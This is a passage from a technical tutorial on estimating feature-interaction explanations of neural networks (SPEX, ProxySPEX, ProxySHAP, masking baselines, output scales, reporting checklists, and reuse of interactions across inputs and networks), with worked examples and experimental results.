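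Flipping 1,000 features one at a time would take 1,000 flips. SPEX instead flips groups of features chosen using a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The code's decoder normally identifies which few bits of a long message were corrupted, and SPEX uses it to identify which few features are in the subset. For 467 to 973 features, 50 such flips are enough.

With the settings used in the experiments, the decoder can identify a group of features if the number of features plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. It can therefore identify a pair despite three wrong signs, but a group of five only if every sign is right. A refinement also uses the size of each flipped sum, because the sign of a sum near zero is doubtful.

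The full procedure has five steps:

1. Draw three independent sets of eight groups, and run the network on all the resulting masks and their flipped versions.
2. Transform the outputs into sums of coefficients.
3. Try to decode a subset from each sum, and check that the subset really belongs to that sum.
4. Estimate the coefficient of each decoded subset by undoing the sign changes and averaging.
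5. Subtract it from the sums that contain it in all three sets, and return to step 3 until no new subsets appear.

Step 5 matters because two large coefficients that share a sum in one set of groups will probably be in different sums in another. Once we find one of them there, we can subtract it from the shared sum and decode the other.

We can take the weights directly from these averages, as the original algorithm does. We can also improve the weights with a regression that has columns only for the subsets found. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists an L1 penalty among the settings tuned for SPEX, which suggests that its version of SPEX ends with such a regression.

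SPEX needs 31,488 runs for 93 to 215 features and 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 runs for 467 to 973 features, so the number of runs grows very slowly with the number of features. All the masks are known in advance, so we can do the runs in parallel.

### SPEX on long texts

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, which DistilBERT classified as positive or negative. They measured how well each explanation predicted the network's output on 10,000 new random masks. The table gives R² for SPEX, for a regression on single words, and for the best regression that included every subset up to some order.

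| Words in the review | Single words | All subsets up to an order | SPEX | Terms found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) | 1.00 | 370 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.98 (order 3) | 0.97 | 209 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) | 0.93 | 150 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | too many | 0.87 | 118 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | too many | 0.76 | 100 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too many | 0.71 | 82 |

SPEX also did better than single features on two question-answering tasks with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. When the features were 64 to 127 sentences from Wikipedia articles, R² was 0.63 for SPEX and 0.53 for single features. When they were 512 to 1,023 words of a passage, it was 0.55 and 0.48. In one example with 128 sentences, the most important group of three was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

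These are real gains, though an R² of 0.55 leaves almost half of the variance unexplained. A long review also probably depends on more than the 82 patterns in the last column of the table. Both the number of terms and R² fall as the reviews get longer, and it would be strange if DistilBERT used fewer patterns in a review of 1,500 words than in one of ten. More likely, long reviews contain many weak interactions that SPEX can't separate from the noise with a fixed number of groups.

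The test masks also limit the conclusion. If we hide each of 1,000 words with probability 1/2, between 450 and 550 words nearly always remain visible. R² therefore measures how well SPEX predicts the network's response to reviews with about half their words hidden, and it is only weak evidence of how well SPEX predicts the response when a few words are hidden.

### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for DistilBERT but not for a large language model. ProxySPEX predicts the outputs equally well with about a tenth as many runs. It first trains a proxy, a model that takes much less compute to run, to predict the network's outputs on masked versions of the one input we want to explain. It then extracts the interactions from the proxy.

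The proxy consists of gradient-boosted trees. At each split, a tree branches on whether one feature is visible or masked, and each path ends at a leaf with a number. The prediction is the sum, over many trees, of the number at the leaf reached in each. Each tree is trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones.

In the review, the average score is 0.75 when "not" is visible and −1.75 when it is masked. Neither "bad" nor "film" changes the average on its own, so the most useful first split in a tree is on "not". After that split, "bad" becomes very informative. Making it visible raises the average from −1 to 2.5 when "not" is visible, and lowers it from 0 to −3.5 when "not" is masked. Splitting on both words gives a tree with four leaves.

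We compute a tree's Fourier coefficients from the leaves upwards. At each question about a feature, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients of the terms without that feature, and half the difference gives those of the terms with it. The branch where "not" is masked has a constant of −1.75 and a coefficient of 1.75 for "bad". The other branch has 0.75 and −1.75. Combining them gives −0.5 for the constant, −1.25 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.75 for the pair, which equal the network's coefficients for those four subsets. The tree leaves out only the terms that involve "film".

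ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of all the trees and keeps the largest. In Butler and colleagues' tests on film reviews and captioned images, about 200 coefficients predicted the outputs nearly as well as the full set. An optional last step refits the chosen coefficients by regression on the original outputs if this reduces the cross-validation error.

The tests covered reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, articles of 64 to 128 sentences, and pictures with captions, which together had 60 to 85 features. ProxySPEX explained the outputs about 15% to 25% better than an L1 regression on single features. It still needed roughly 7,000 to 28,000 masks for a text of 400 words. Training the trees also takes time, so the speedup over SPEX is smaller than the reduction in model runs. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX for DistilBERT and five times as fast for the larger CLIP model.

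### The hierarchy assumption

The trees work well because when a Fourier term is large, the terms for smaller subsets of its features tend to be large too. Butler and colleagues measure this tendency with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest terms, we remove one feature at a time and find the fraction of the resulting subsets that are also among the k largest. The rate is the average of these fractions. The five non-zero coefficients in our review have a rate of 73%. The pair "not" and "film", for example, counts as one half, because "not" has a non-zero coefficient and "film" doesn't. For 20 inputs from the review and captioning tasks, the rate was consistently above 80%.

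This hierarchy partly reflects the choice of Fourier terms. Suppose the output is 8 when three particular words are all visible and 0 otherwise. The network has a single Harsanyi interaction and doesn't respond to any smaller group. But the Fourier coefficients for all eight subsets of those words are 1 or −1, so the direct subset rate is 100%. A high rate is a good reason to expect trees to find the interactions, but it doesn't show that the network builds large patterns out of smaller ones.

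Trees are hard to fit to a network that lacks this hierarchy. In our earlier example, the output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Neither input changes the average output by itself, so splitting on either one alone doesn't improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues found that trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten parity terms of five features each. SPEX doesn't depend on hierarchy, so it is the safer choice if we suspect such patterns and can run the network as many times as it requires.

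### ProxySHAP: exact indices from the trees

ProxySPEX has two further weaknesses. A tree of depth d can have as many as 4^d Fourier coefficients, so converting deep trees takes a lot of computation, and dropping the smaller coefficients reduces accuracy. The coefficients also describe the trees rather than the network, so even an exact conversion keeps any errors the trees make about an interaction. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, addresses both problems.

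It avoids Fourier terms by working with one leaf at a time. An input reaches a leaf if certain features are visible and certain others are masked. In our tree, the leaf with value −3.5 requires "bad" to be visible and "not" to be masked, so its contribution to the output is

$$-3.5\,x_b\,(1 - x_n) = -3.5\,x_b + 3.5\,x_n x_b$$

These are AND terms, and we know how each index distributes an AND among smaller subsets. For the pair "not" and "bad", this leaf contributes 3.5 to the Shapley interaction index. The leaf with only "not" visible contributes 1, the leaf with both visible 2.5, and the last leaf 0, which gives the correct total of 7.

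A leaf that requires many masked features would produce a very long list of AND terms. But an index treats ANDs of the same size alike, so we can count them instead of listing them. Suppose a leaf has value c and requires r visible and h masked features, and that u of the features in S are among the masked ones. If every feature in S is one of those the leaf asks about, the leaf contributes

$$c \sum_{i=0}^{h-u} (-1)^{i+u} \binom{h-u}{i}\, q_{r+u+i}$$

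to the index of S, where q_t is the share of an AND of t features that goes to S. Otherwise it contributes nothing. For the Shapley interaction index, q_t is 1/(t − |S| + 1). Other shares give the Banzhaf, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf weights.

The time needed to compute one interaction grows in proportion to the size of the trees, not exponentially with their depth. Thies and colleagues found this method from 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast as computing interactions through Fourier coefficients, except on some very shallow trees.

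### The residual correction

All these indices are linear, so the network's index is the trees' index plus the index of the trees' errors. We know the errors on every mask we have run. ProxySHAP estimates the index of the errors by direct averaging, as SHAP-IQ does, and adds the estimate to the trees' index.

In the review, the tree with two questions ignores "film", so its interaction between "not" and "film" is 0. Its errors are 0.5 for "bad" alone and for the full review, −0.5 for "not bad" and "bad film", and 0 for the other four inputs. The joint effect of "not" and "film" on these errors is 0 with "bad" masked and 2 with "bad" visible. The average is 1, and adding it to the tree's 0 gives the correct interaction.

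The corrected value is exact when all 2ⁿ masks are used, no matter how poorly the trees fit. With only a sample of the masks, the correction may add more noise than it removes, because the variance of direct averaging grows quickly with the number of features and the order of the interaction. In Thies and colleagues' experiments, the correction improved the estimates for pairs with up to 90 features if there were enough masks. For triples, it made the estimates worse above 30 features, even with many masks.

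This is why they recommend the correction mainly below 30 features. For larger inputs, they advise using it only if the number of masks is much larger than n^(k−1), where k is the highest interaction order to be estimated. They also tried training the trees on half the masks and estimating the correction from the other half. This did worse than using all the masks for both steps, even though trees make smaller errors on masks they were trained on.

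### Results on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX, KernelSHAP-IQ and several averaging methods on 54 datasets, explaining 30 inputs from each. Previously, ProxySPEX was the most accurate method with few masks, and KernelSHAP-IQ was the most accurate with many. ProxySHAP had lower errors than either in most cases, often by orders of magnitude.

The comparison isn't quite fair to ProxySPEX, which normally tunes its trees by cross-validation. Thies and colleagues used default settings so that all the proxy methods would have the same trees. They also kept only enough Fourier coefficients to cover 95% of the sum of all the squared coefficients. When they kept more, ProxySPEX became nearly as accurate as ProxySHAP but much slower. Much of the accuracy gap therefore comes from the discarded coefficients.

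For our purposes, it matters more that the benchmark's neural networks all have few features. Thirty of the 54 datasets use neural networks, but only one of these networks has more than 25 features, a molecule classifier with 35. The language test uses reviews of 14 words. In all the larger cases, including three with more than 1,000 features, the model being explained is itself a set of boosted trees. Thies and colleagues chose tree models because they could compute the exact interactions for them, and they acknowledge that this choice may favour a proxy made of trees. So the benchmark is strong evidence that the weights are accurate for neural networks with few features and for large tree-based models, but it doesn't establish how accurate they are for a neural network with hundreds of features.

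The closest test to this scale is the CLIP experiment described earlier, which has about 60 to 72 features. No exact weights are available, so the researchers ranked the features by their estimated effects, then added or removed them in that order and recorded how the output changed. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than both ProxySPEX and a regression on all pairs, and took about a tenth as long as ProxySPEX. The correction made ProxySHAP ten times slower and didn't improve the result.

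### What a proxy can miss

A proxy gives an interaction a weight of exactly zero if no tree splits on all of its features along a single path to a leaf. Trees of depth three, for instance, can't contain an interaction of four features. A zero may mean that the network has no such interaction, that the trees were too shallow, or that there were too few masks to detect it. For more than 1,000 features, Thies and colleagues got better results with 2,000 trees of depth three than with the default 100 trees of depth six.

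Without the correction, a proxy can stay wrong no matter how many masks are used. In their OddSHAP comparison, Fumagalli and colleagues also used an uncorrected tree proxy to estimate Shapley values. With about 100 masks per feature, it was less accurate than a plain regression on single features for seven of the eight models. For DistilBERT, its average squared error was almost five times the regression's.

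We can detect some of these failures by testing the proxy on new masks. If it predicts the network's output poorly, we shouldn't trust its interactions. Good predictions are less conclusive, because a weak interaction may have little effect on R² even if it is the one we care about.

### When plain regression is better

With a few dozen features and many model evaluations, it's often better to include every candidate subset than to search for the important ones. For pairs on datasets with around 30 features, KernelSHAP-IQ did better than ProxySHAP once it had enough masks. In the SPEX experiments, a regression with all groups of up to three sentences did better than SPEX for articles of 16 to 31 sentences, with an R² of 0.72 against 0.67. For a real-estate model with 15 features, Fumagalli and colleagues found that a regression with all triples estimated Shapley values with about one fortieth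 of the squared error of a corrected tree proxy.

We can also use parity terms as the columns of an ordinary regression. Without a penalty, this gives the same predictions as using AND terms, because the two kinds of term can represent the same functions up to the same order. With an L1 penalty, the predictions can differ, because a function with few large terms of one kind may need many of the other. Kang and colleagues found that an L1 fit on parity terms usually predicted new masks better than the standard fits for Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, and they suggest using it instead of SPEX when the list of candidates is short enough.

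## How the choice of mask, features and output changes the weights

The weights depend on the set function we define as well as on the network. If we mask a word differently, divide a picture into different patches, or use a probability instead of a logit as the output, we get a different set function from the same network, and its weights can differ in size, sign and number.

### Deleting a feature

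The most literal way to remove a word is to delete it, which requires no baseline value. Deleting "not" from "not bad film" leaves "bad film", an ordinary phrase. But deletion also shifts the later words and often leaves a broken sentence. It usually isn't possible for tables and pictures.

We could instead train a separate network for every subset of features, which would take 1,024 networks for ten features. Covert and colleagues point out that the predictions for partial inputs then no longer come from the network we wanted to explain. Suppose two columns of a table contain nearly the same information, and the original network uses only the first. A network trained without the first column will learn to use the second, which then gets a large weight.

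Another option is to hide features at random during the original training, so that the network learns to treat a zero as a missing value. Masked inputs then resemble its training data, but we can't use this method on a network that is already trained.

### Fixed baselines

Most interaction studies of neural networks use a fixed baseline. The function f = x₁·x₂, with both features equal to 1, shows how much the weights depend on that baseline.

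| Baseline | v(∅) | I(1) | I(2) | I(12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the baseline (0, 0), the output stays at 0 until both features are unmasked, so only the pair has a nonzero weight. With the baseline (2, 2), the fully masked output is 4. Unmasking either feature alone gives 1 × 2 = 2, so each feature has a weight of 2 − 4 = −2, and the pair has a weight of 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = 1. Each feature's Shapley value falls from 0.5 to −1.5.

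The pair's weight is the same in both rows only by coincidence. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) derives the weight as (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂) for a baseline (b₁, b₂), so it can be positive or negative, and it is zero whenever either feature equals its baseline. For the same reason, if we mask patches of a photograph with black, a patch that is already black can't get any weight, even if it shows the cat we are asking about.

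All four rows are correct. The first explains why the output is 1 rather than 0, and the second why it is 1 rather than 4. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if a study doesn't state its baseline or presents the result as independent of any baseline.

Some baselines are poor stand-ins for missing information. Black or grey squares can add edges to a picture. Blurring a patch leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable, so Covert and colleagues don't count it as full removal. Masked text isn't necessarily neutral either. Fumagalli and colleagues ran a sentiment model, with scores from −1 to 1, on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The full sentence scored 0.81, and the fully masked one scored 0.54, so the weights of the words and their combinations explain a change of only 0.28.

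### Averaging over other data

To avoid relying on a single baseline, we can replace the masked features with their values from another row of the data, run the network, and average the outputs over many rows. This gives the marginal (or interventional) set function, which is the default in the SHAP library.

Interaction weights are linear in the outputs, so the marginal weights are the averages of the weights for the individual baselines. If half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (2, 2), the product has v(∅) = 2, a weight of −1 for each feature and a weight of 1 for the pair. The average row is (1, 1), and using it as a single baseline would make all three weights zero. Averaging over the data can therefore give different weights from masking with the average row. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same weights for linear functions. The two methods also give the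 same weights for products like ours if the features are independent.

The conditional set function averages only over data consistent with the features we keep. If we keep a person's height of 190 cm and mask their body weight, we fill in the body weights of people of that height. This can create or remove interactions when features are correlated, but it makes no difference when they are independent.

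Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If one of them is 1, the expected value of the other is 0.9. The table gives the weights for a sum and a product when both features equal 1.

| Masking | Sum: each feature | Sum: pair | Product: v(∅) | Product: each feature | Product: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
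| marginal | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| conditional | 1.9 | −1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Under the conditional choice, a plain sum has a strong negative interaction. Unmasking x₁ raises the expected sum from 0 to 1.9, because x₂ can be roughly predicted from x₁. Each feature's weight therefore includes most of the other's contribution, and the pair's weight of −1.8 removes the double counting. For the product, the pair's weight is nearly zero, even though the function only multiplies its inputs, because either feature alone predicts the output fairly well.

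A conditional interaction therefore depends on both the network and the data distribution. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) makes a related distinction, attributing departures from additivity to dependence between features under the conditional choice and to interactions in the model under the interventional one. The size of a marginal interaction can still depend on the correlation, as the 1.9 in the table shows, but if a function is additive, its marginal interactions are zero whatever the correlation.

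The conditional choice can also give weight to features that the network ignores. If the output is x₁, unmasking x₂ alone still raises the expected output to 0.9. Feature 2 has a weight of 0.9, the pair has −0.9, and the Shapley value of x₂ is 0.45. The dummy property still holds, because it applies only to features that never change v, and x₂ does change v. In a simulation with four features and correlations of 0.9, Fumagalli and colleagues found that a feature absent from the true formula had as large an individual conditional effect as the three features in it.

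Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Adler and colleagues find it useful because it can reveal indirect influence, while Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical.

### Inputs the network has never seen

The main argument for the conditional choice is that the alternatives run the network on unrealistic inputs. In our example, about 95% of real rows with x₁ = 1 have an x₂ between 0.03 and 1.77, but about 55% of the values that the marginal method would insert for x₂ are outside this range. The network saw few or no such combinations in training, so its outputs for them are extrapolations.

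The choice of mask matters because two networks can give the same output on all real inputs and still have different interactions. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are duplicate columns, so in every row both are 0 or both are 1. A network that computes x₁·x₂ then gives the same output for every row as one that returns x₁. With the baseline (0, 0), the input (1, 1) has only a pair term in the first network and only a term for x₁ in the second. The conditional set function is the same for both networks. If 0 and 1 are equally common, it gives each feature a weight of 0.5 and the pair a weight of −0.5 for this input.

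So the fixed baseline reveals a real difference between the networks that appears only on inputs that never occur. Someone can exploit this to hide a network's behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves differently on the unrealistic inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so its explanations look harmless.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice between marginal and conditional should depend on the application. In a study of gene expression in a blood cancer, the conditional choice identified more of the true underlying variables, which is what a biologist would want. To learn how a network combines its inputs, a fixed baseline or the marginal choice usually seems better to me, because correlation alone then can't produce an interaction. We should still check whether the result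 depends on a few implausible inputs.

The choices also differ in how much computation they need. A fixed baseline takes one run per mask. Fumagalli and colleagues average over 512 rows for the marginal choice, so evaluating all the masks of ten features would take more than 500,000 runs. The conditional choice also requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. Olsen and Christensen (2026) describe two ways to get one in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. We can sample plausible values for the masked features and average the outputs, or train a regression to predict the network's output from the visible features alone. The most accurate regressions usually involve a separate model for each subset, which means 254 models for eight features.

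TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables, avoids the repeated training because it makes predictions from a dataset given as context. In most of the tests it gave the most accurate Shapley values, and in the rest it was only slightly worse than the best method and much faster. The tests didn't cover interactions, where the errors in these conditional averages would add up, especially at high orders. For pictures, a generative model can fill in the masked regions, but its mistakes then become part of the set function.

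### Learning the baseline

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, propose using the network to determine the baseline. They define a feature as truly absent when its baseline value produces the fewest interactions. Their motivation is the pattern we saw with the product, where the baseline (0, 0) gives one term and (2, 2) gives four, including the constant. They prove that m wrong baseline values can turn a single product of this kind into as many as 2^m terms.

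Minimising the number of interactions directly would take too long. Spurious terms tend to be of low order, so the baselines are instead adjusted by gradient descent to reduce the average effect of unmasking a feature when few others are visible. For a single input, this kind of objective has a useless solution: setting the baseline equal to the input, so that masking does nothing. Fitting the same baselines to many different inputs rules this out.

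In a test on 100 invented functions, where the right baseline value of each feature is 0 or 1, the learned values were on the correct side of 0.5 in 98% to 99% of cases. On a set of arithmetic functions, the learned baselines gave correct Shapley values for 100% of the features, compared with 83% for a baseline of zero and 73% for the mean.

The ratio R measures how much interaction remains in partly masked images, and a lower value is better. It is the total size of the interactions in a masked image minus the total for white noise, all divided by the total for the original image.

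| Images | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The learned baselines did best on both, although the test used only 20 images from each dataset. But R measures nearly the same thing that the method is designed to reduce. The tests on invented functions have a similar problem, because the "correct" baseline is the one that gives the simplest explanation. These results show that the method finds baselines with few interactions, but not that such baselines represent missing information.

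In a more independent experiment, Ren and colleagues used images with small adversarial changes, which are designed to fool a network, as the initial baselines. Learning moved the baselines closer to the original images. The distance fell from 2.33 to 0.43 for one digit classifier, but only from 1.19 to 1.11 for the photograph classifier.

Learned baselines are a reasonable way to get a short explanation, but not to test whether networks have short explanations, because they are chosen to make the explanation short. A study that uses them to count interactions should also report the count for an ordinary baseline. It would also help to repeat the whole procedure on a network with random parameters. If that network's explanations became just as short, we could learn little about what training had produced from how short the explanations were.

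### Which features vary, and which stay visible

Grouping features hides the interactions within each group. If we treat "not bad" as one feature of our film review, it has a weight of 2, "film" has a weight of 0, and their interaction has a weight of 1. The interaction of 6 between "not" and "bad", the largest in the review, is now one of the terms summed to give the weight of 2. In general, the weight of a set of groups is the sum of the original weights for every set of features that contains at least one feature from each of those groups and none from outside them.

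Splitting a feature can raise the order of an interaction. Suppose a network responds to the word "disappointed", which its tokeniser divides into three pieces, and masking any piece removes the whole effect. The effect is one first-order term if the whole word is a feature, and one third-order term if each piece is a feature. So whether most interactions are of low order depends on how the input is divided as well as on the network. Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful phrases by hand as features for their language models. This makes the explanations easier to read, but it probably also puts some of the strongest interactions inside the features, where the method can't detect them.

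A related problem arises when some features are never masked. With "film" always visible, the interaction between "not" and "bad" was 8 instead of 6, because it included the three-word weight. Zhang and colleagues always left 15 of the 25 blocks visible in their image experiments, so every weight they report is a sum of 2¹⁵ (32,768) weights of the full 25-block decomposition. Large weights of opposite sign may cancel in these sums, so a short explanation for ten blocks doesn't imply a short one for the whole picture.

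The ten most active blocks also aren't a representative sample of the picture. The explanation describes how the output changes as we remove these blocks and keep the rest of the scene. That is sensible to study, but it is narrower than how the network recognises the picture.

Those experiments mask an early layer instead of the pixels, so the features are the outputs of the first few layers, and the set function describes only the layers after them. If the early layers combine neighbouring pixels into an edge, that combination happens inside a feature. In the VGG-16 network, each value at the masked layer depends on a 14-by-14-pixel region, so adjacent blocks depend on some of the same pixels. Masking this layer avoids painting squares onto the picture that the first layers would detect, though later layers may still respond to the border of a masked block.

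### Log odds or probability

Even with the masks and features fixed, we can create or remove interactions by changing the scale of the output. Suppose two features each add 2 to the log odds, whatever else is present. On that scale they don't interact. The table shows how the weights change if we convert the four outputs to probabilities before computing them.

| Log odds with none, one, both unmasked | Probabilities | Weight of each feature | Weight of the pair |
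|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, 0 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.28 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | 0.38 | −0.28 |

The same two features can reinforce each other, act independently or weaken each other's effect, depending only on where the log odds start. The curve that converts log odds into probabilities is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0 and 1. In the first row, one feature moves the output to a steeper part of the curve, where the other has more effect. In the last row, the first feature raises the probability most of the way to 100%, so the second can add little.

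For "not bad film", the interaction between "not" and "bad" is 6 in log odds and 1.06 in probability, and the three-word interaction is 2 in log odds and 0.10 in probability. The three-word interaction is therefore a third as large as the two-word one in log odds, but only about a tenth as large in probability. The number of important interactions also depends on the scale. If we keep only the interactions larger than 5% of the largest one, the review has five terms in log odds but four in probability.

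Log odds are easy to confuse with probabilities. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) fits interaction weights to clinical features to help diagnose APDS, a rare disease. The model converts the sum of the weighted terms into a probability, so the weights are in log odds, but the paper describes them as contributions to the probability of the disease. A contribution of 1 in log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%.

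The better scale depends on the purpose. Log odds are better for studying how a network combines evidence, and they don't produce interactions merely because the probability is near 0 or 1. Probabilities are better if a decision depends on them, for example if a doctor orders a test whenever the risk exceeds 10%.

### What a study should report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that give one number per feature. Most of the items also apply to interactions. The table adapts those that specify the set function and how it is estimated, and the last row adds settings that matter only for interactions.

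| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Output | the network, the class or token, and the scale (logit, log odds or probability) |
| Features | how the study divides the input, how it selects features, and which parts always stay visible |
| Masking | the layer, and the baseline value or the data that replace a masked feature |
| Set function | fixed baseline, marginal or conditional, and the number of replacement rows |
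| Masks | their number and distribution, the random seeds, and the uncertainty of the estimates |
| Weights | the index or type of term, the maximum order, any penalty or tolerance, and the cutoff for a "salient" interaction |

The checklist also covers which axioms the method satisfies, how faithful and stable the explanation is, and which known problems apply. One of its examples is a credit model with 14 columns and a disclosed correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. Another item is a test on a network with random parameters or one trained on shuffled labels. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't reveal much about what the original network learned. The checklist is a proposal, and no professional body has adopted it.

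Sarpong and Commey suggest a similar order of checks when two explanations disagree. We should first check that both explain the same output with the same features, then compare their set functions and baselines, and then estimate the sampling error of each. In our product example, the second check is enough to explain why one explanation has a single term and another has four.

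## What the estimated weights tell us about a network

An interaction weight has the same units as the output we chose to explain. In a language-model example from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" in a physics prompt have a joint weight of 0.41 for the next token "acceleration". The output is in log odds, so this interaction multiplies the odds of "acceleration" by about 1.5. For a prompt about electromagnetism, Li and colleagues give a weight of 1.88 for "create", "magnetic" and "around", which multiplies the odds of "conductors" by about 6.6.

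A weight's sign is relative to the terms for smaller subsets. A weight of −2 for three words means that those smaller terms add up to 2 more than the network's output for the phrase, so the output itself can still be positive.

### One set of weights, two networks

In "not bad film", the weight of 6 for "not" and "bad" is a fact about the network's outputs. It's tempting to conclude that the network has a part that detects "not bad". But suppose we leave "film" masked and compare two small networks:

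$$v_1 = -x_n - 3x_b + 6\,(x_n \text{ and } x_b), \qquad v_2 = 5x_n + 3x_b - 6\,(x_n \text{ or } x_b)$$

Two networks can both give 0 with no words, −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 2 for "not bad", and so have the same Harsanyi interactions, but compute these scores differently. The first network has a unit that switches on only when both words are present and adds 6. The second instead has a unit that switches on when at least one of the words is present and subtracts 6, and "bad" has a positive direct effect. If we disable the special unit, the score of "not bad" falls to −4 in the first network and rises to 8 in the second. Masking words can't distinguish the networks, because their outputs are the same for every mask.

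We should therefore separate three increasingly strong claims about interaction weights. The first is that they predict the network's outputs on masked versions of one input, and the evidence for this is strong when the input is short. The second is that the groups with large weights are patterns the network reuses on other inputs, or that other networks also learn. The third is that the weights show how the network computes its output internally. Evidence of reuse makes the weights more useful, but it can't establish the third claim, because the two networks above would pass any test of reuse equally well.

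### Reuse across inputs

Li and Zhang (2023) asked in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* whether the decomposition might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the outputs. They argued that if it were, the large interactions for one input would be unlikely to reappear for another.

To test this, they list the salient interactions for many inputs of the same category and collect the most frequent ones in a dictionary. They then measure what share of each input's salient interactions the dictionary contains, and average this share over the inputs. The features must correspond across inputs, so the test suits tables, faces and labelled object parts better than free text, where words in the same position in different sentences need not correspond.

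In 2023, dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, each divided into nine parts such as the nose, the chin and the left eye. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions for a ResNet-50 classifier. A dictionary of the same size covered 68.7% for PointNet on 100 motorbikes, each also divided into nine parts.

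A random dictionary of 100 terms is too easy a comparison. Nine features allow about 1,000 different AND and OR terms, so it would cover only about 10% of the salient interactions. Only 81 possible terms are of order one or two: nine single features, 36 AND pairs and 36 OR pairs. If most salient interactions are of low order, a dictionary containing all 81 would cover most of them for any network, whatever it had learned about faces. The researchers also measured coverage on the inputs they used to build the dictionary, so coverage would probably be somewhat lower on new photographs. A better test would use new inputs and compare the dictionary with another that has the same number of terms of each order.

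Li and Zhang also checked whether an interaction keeps its sign from one input to the next. In their PointNet experiment, the light, front wheel and mid frame of a motorbike had a positive joint weight on all five examples shown. For each interaction, they computed the share of inputs on which it had its more common sign. The average share, weighted by how often each interaction was salient, was usually above 80%. Random signs would also give more than 50%, because they chose the more common sign after seeing the data. With ten inputs, the expected share would be 62%.

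The most convincing part of the study tests cases where interactions should fail to recur across inputs. Li and Zhang trained networks to infer a location from the strength of wifi signals, and gave random labels to some of the training examples. The more labels they randomised, the fewer interactions recurred and the less consistent their signs became. Adding noise to the signals had the same effect. The interactions still reproduced every output exactly, as they must, so recurrence reflects something about what the network learned that the exact match can't show.

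### Reuse across networks

Interactions are easy to compare across networks because two networks can have the same input features, even though their neurons have no common numbering. Li and Zhang trained pairs of networks for the same task, with different starting parameters or different architectures. Roughly half of the interactions that exceeded 5% of the largest one in the first network were also salient in the second. The share rose to as much as 95% when they counted only the first network's strongest interactions. It was usually below 5% for random sets of the same size, although these sets weren't matched by interaction order.

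Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of language models: Qwen2.5-7B with a DeepSeek model built on Llama, and Phi-4 with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt and explained a next token that was most likely under both. They counted an AND interaction as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. Interactions of one or two words were shared most often. There were too few interactions of orders eight to ten to support a conclusion.

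The fitting procedure can affect such comparisons. We saw that two fits of the same BERT model to the same sentence had an overlap of only 21%, so two models could appear to differ just because the fits produced different, equally short explanations. Chen and colleagues try to solve this by fitting the explanations of several networks together. For each group of features, their main penalty counts only the largest weight across the networks. If two networks both have a weight of 3 for the same pair of words, the penalty is 3, but it is 6 if the weights belong to different pairs. A smaller ordinary penalty on all the weights discourages redundant terms.

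With this method, BERT-base and BERT-large shared more interactions than when each network was fitted separately. The same was true of LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and of two image classifiers. The explanations were slightly less sparse. Because the method rewards overlap, we can't take all of the increase as evidence about the networks. It would help to know how much overlap the method finds between a trained network and one trained on random labels.

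Chen and colleagues regard interactions shared across networks as more faithful. Such interactions may well be more useful for learning about the task, but they are not necessarily more faithful to a particular network. If a network has memorised a mislabelled photograph, the memorised pattern may be the correct explanation of its output, even though no other network has it.

### Which interactions generalise

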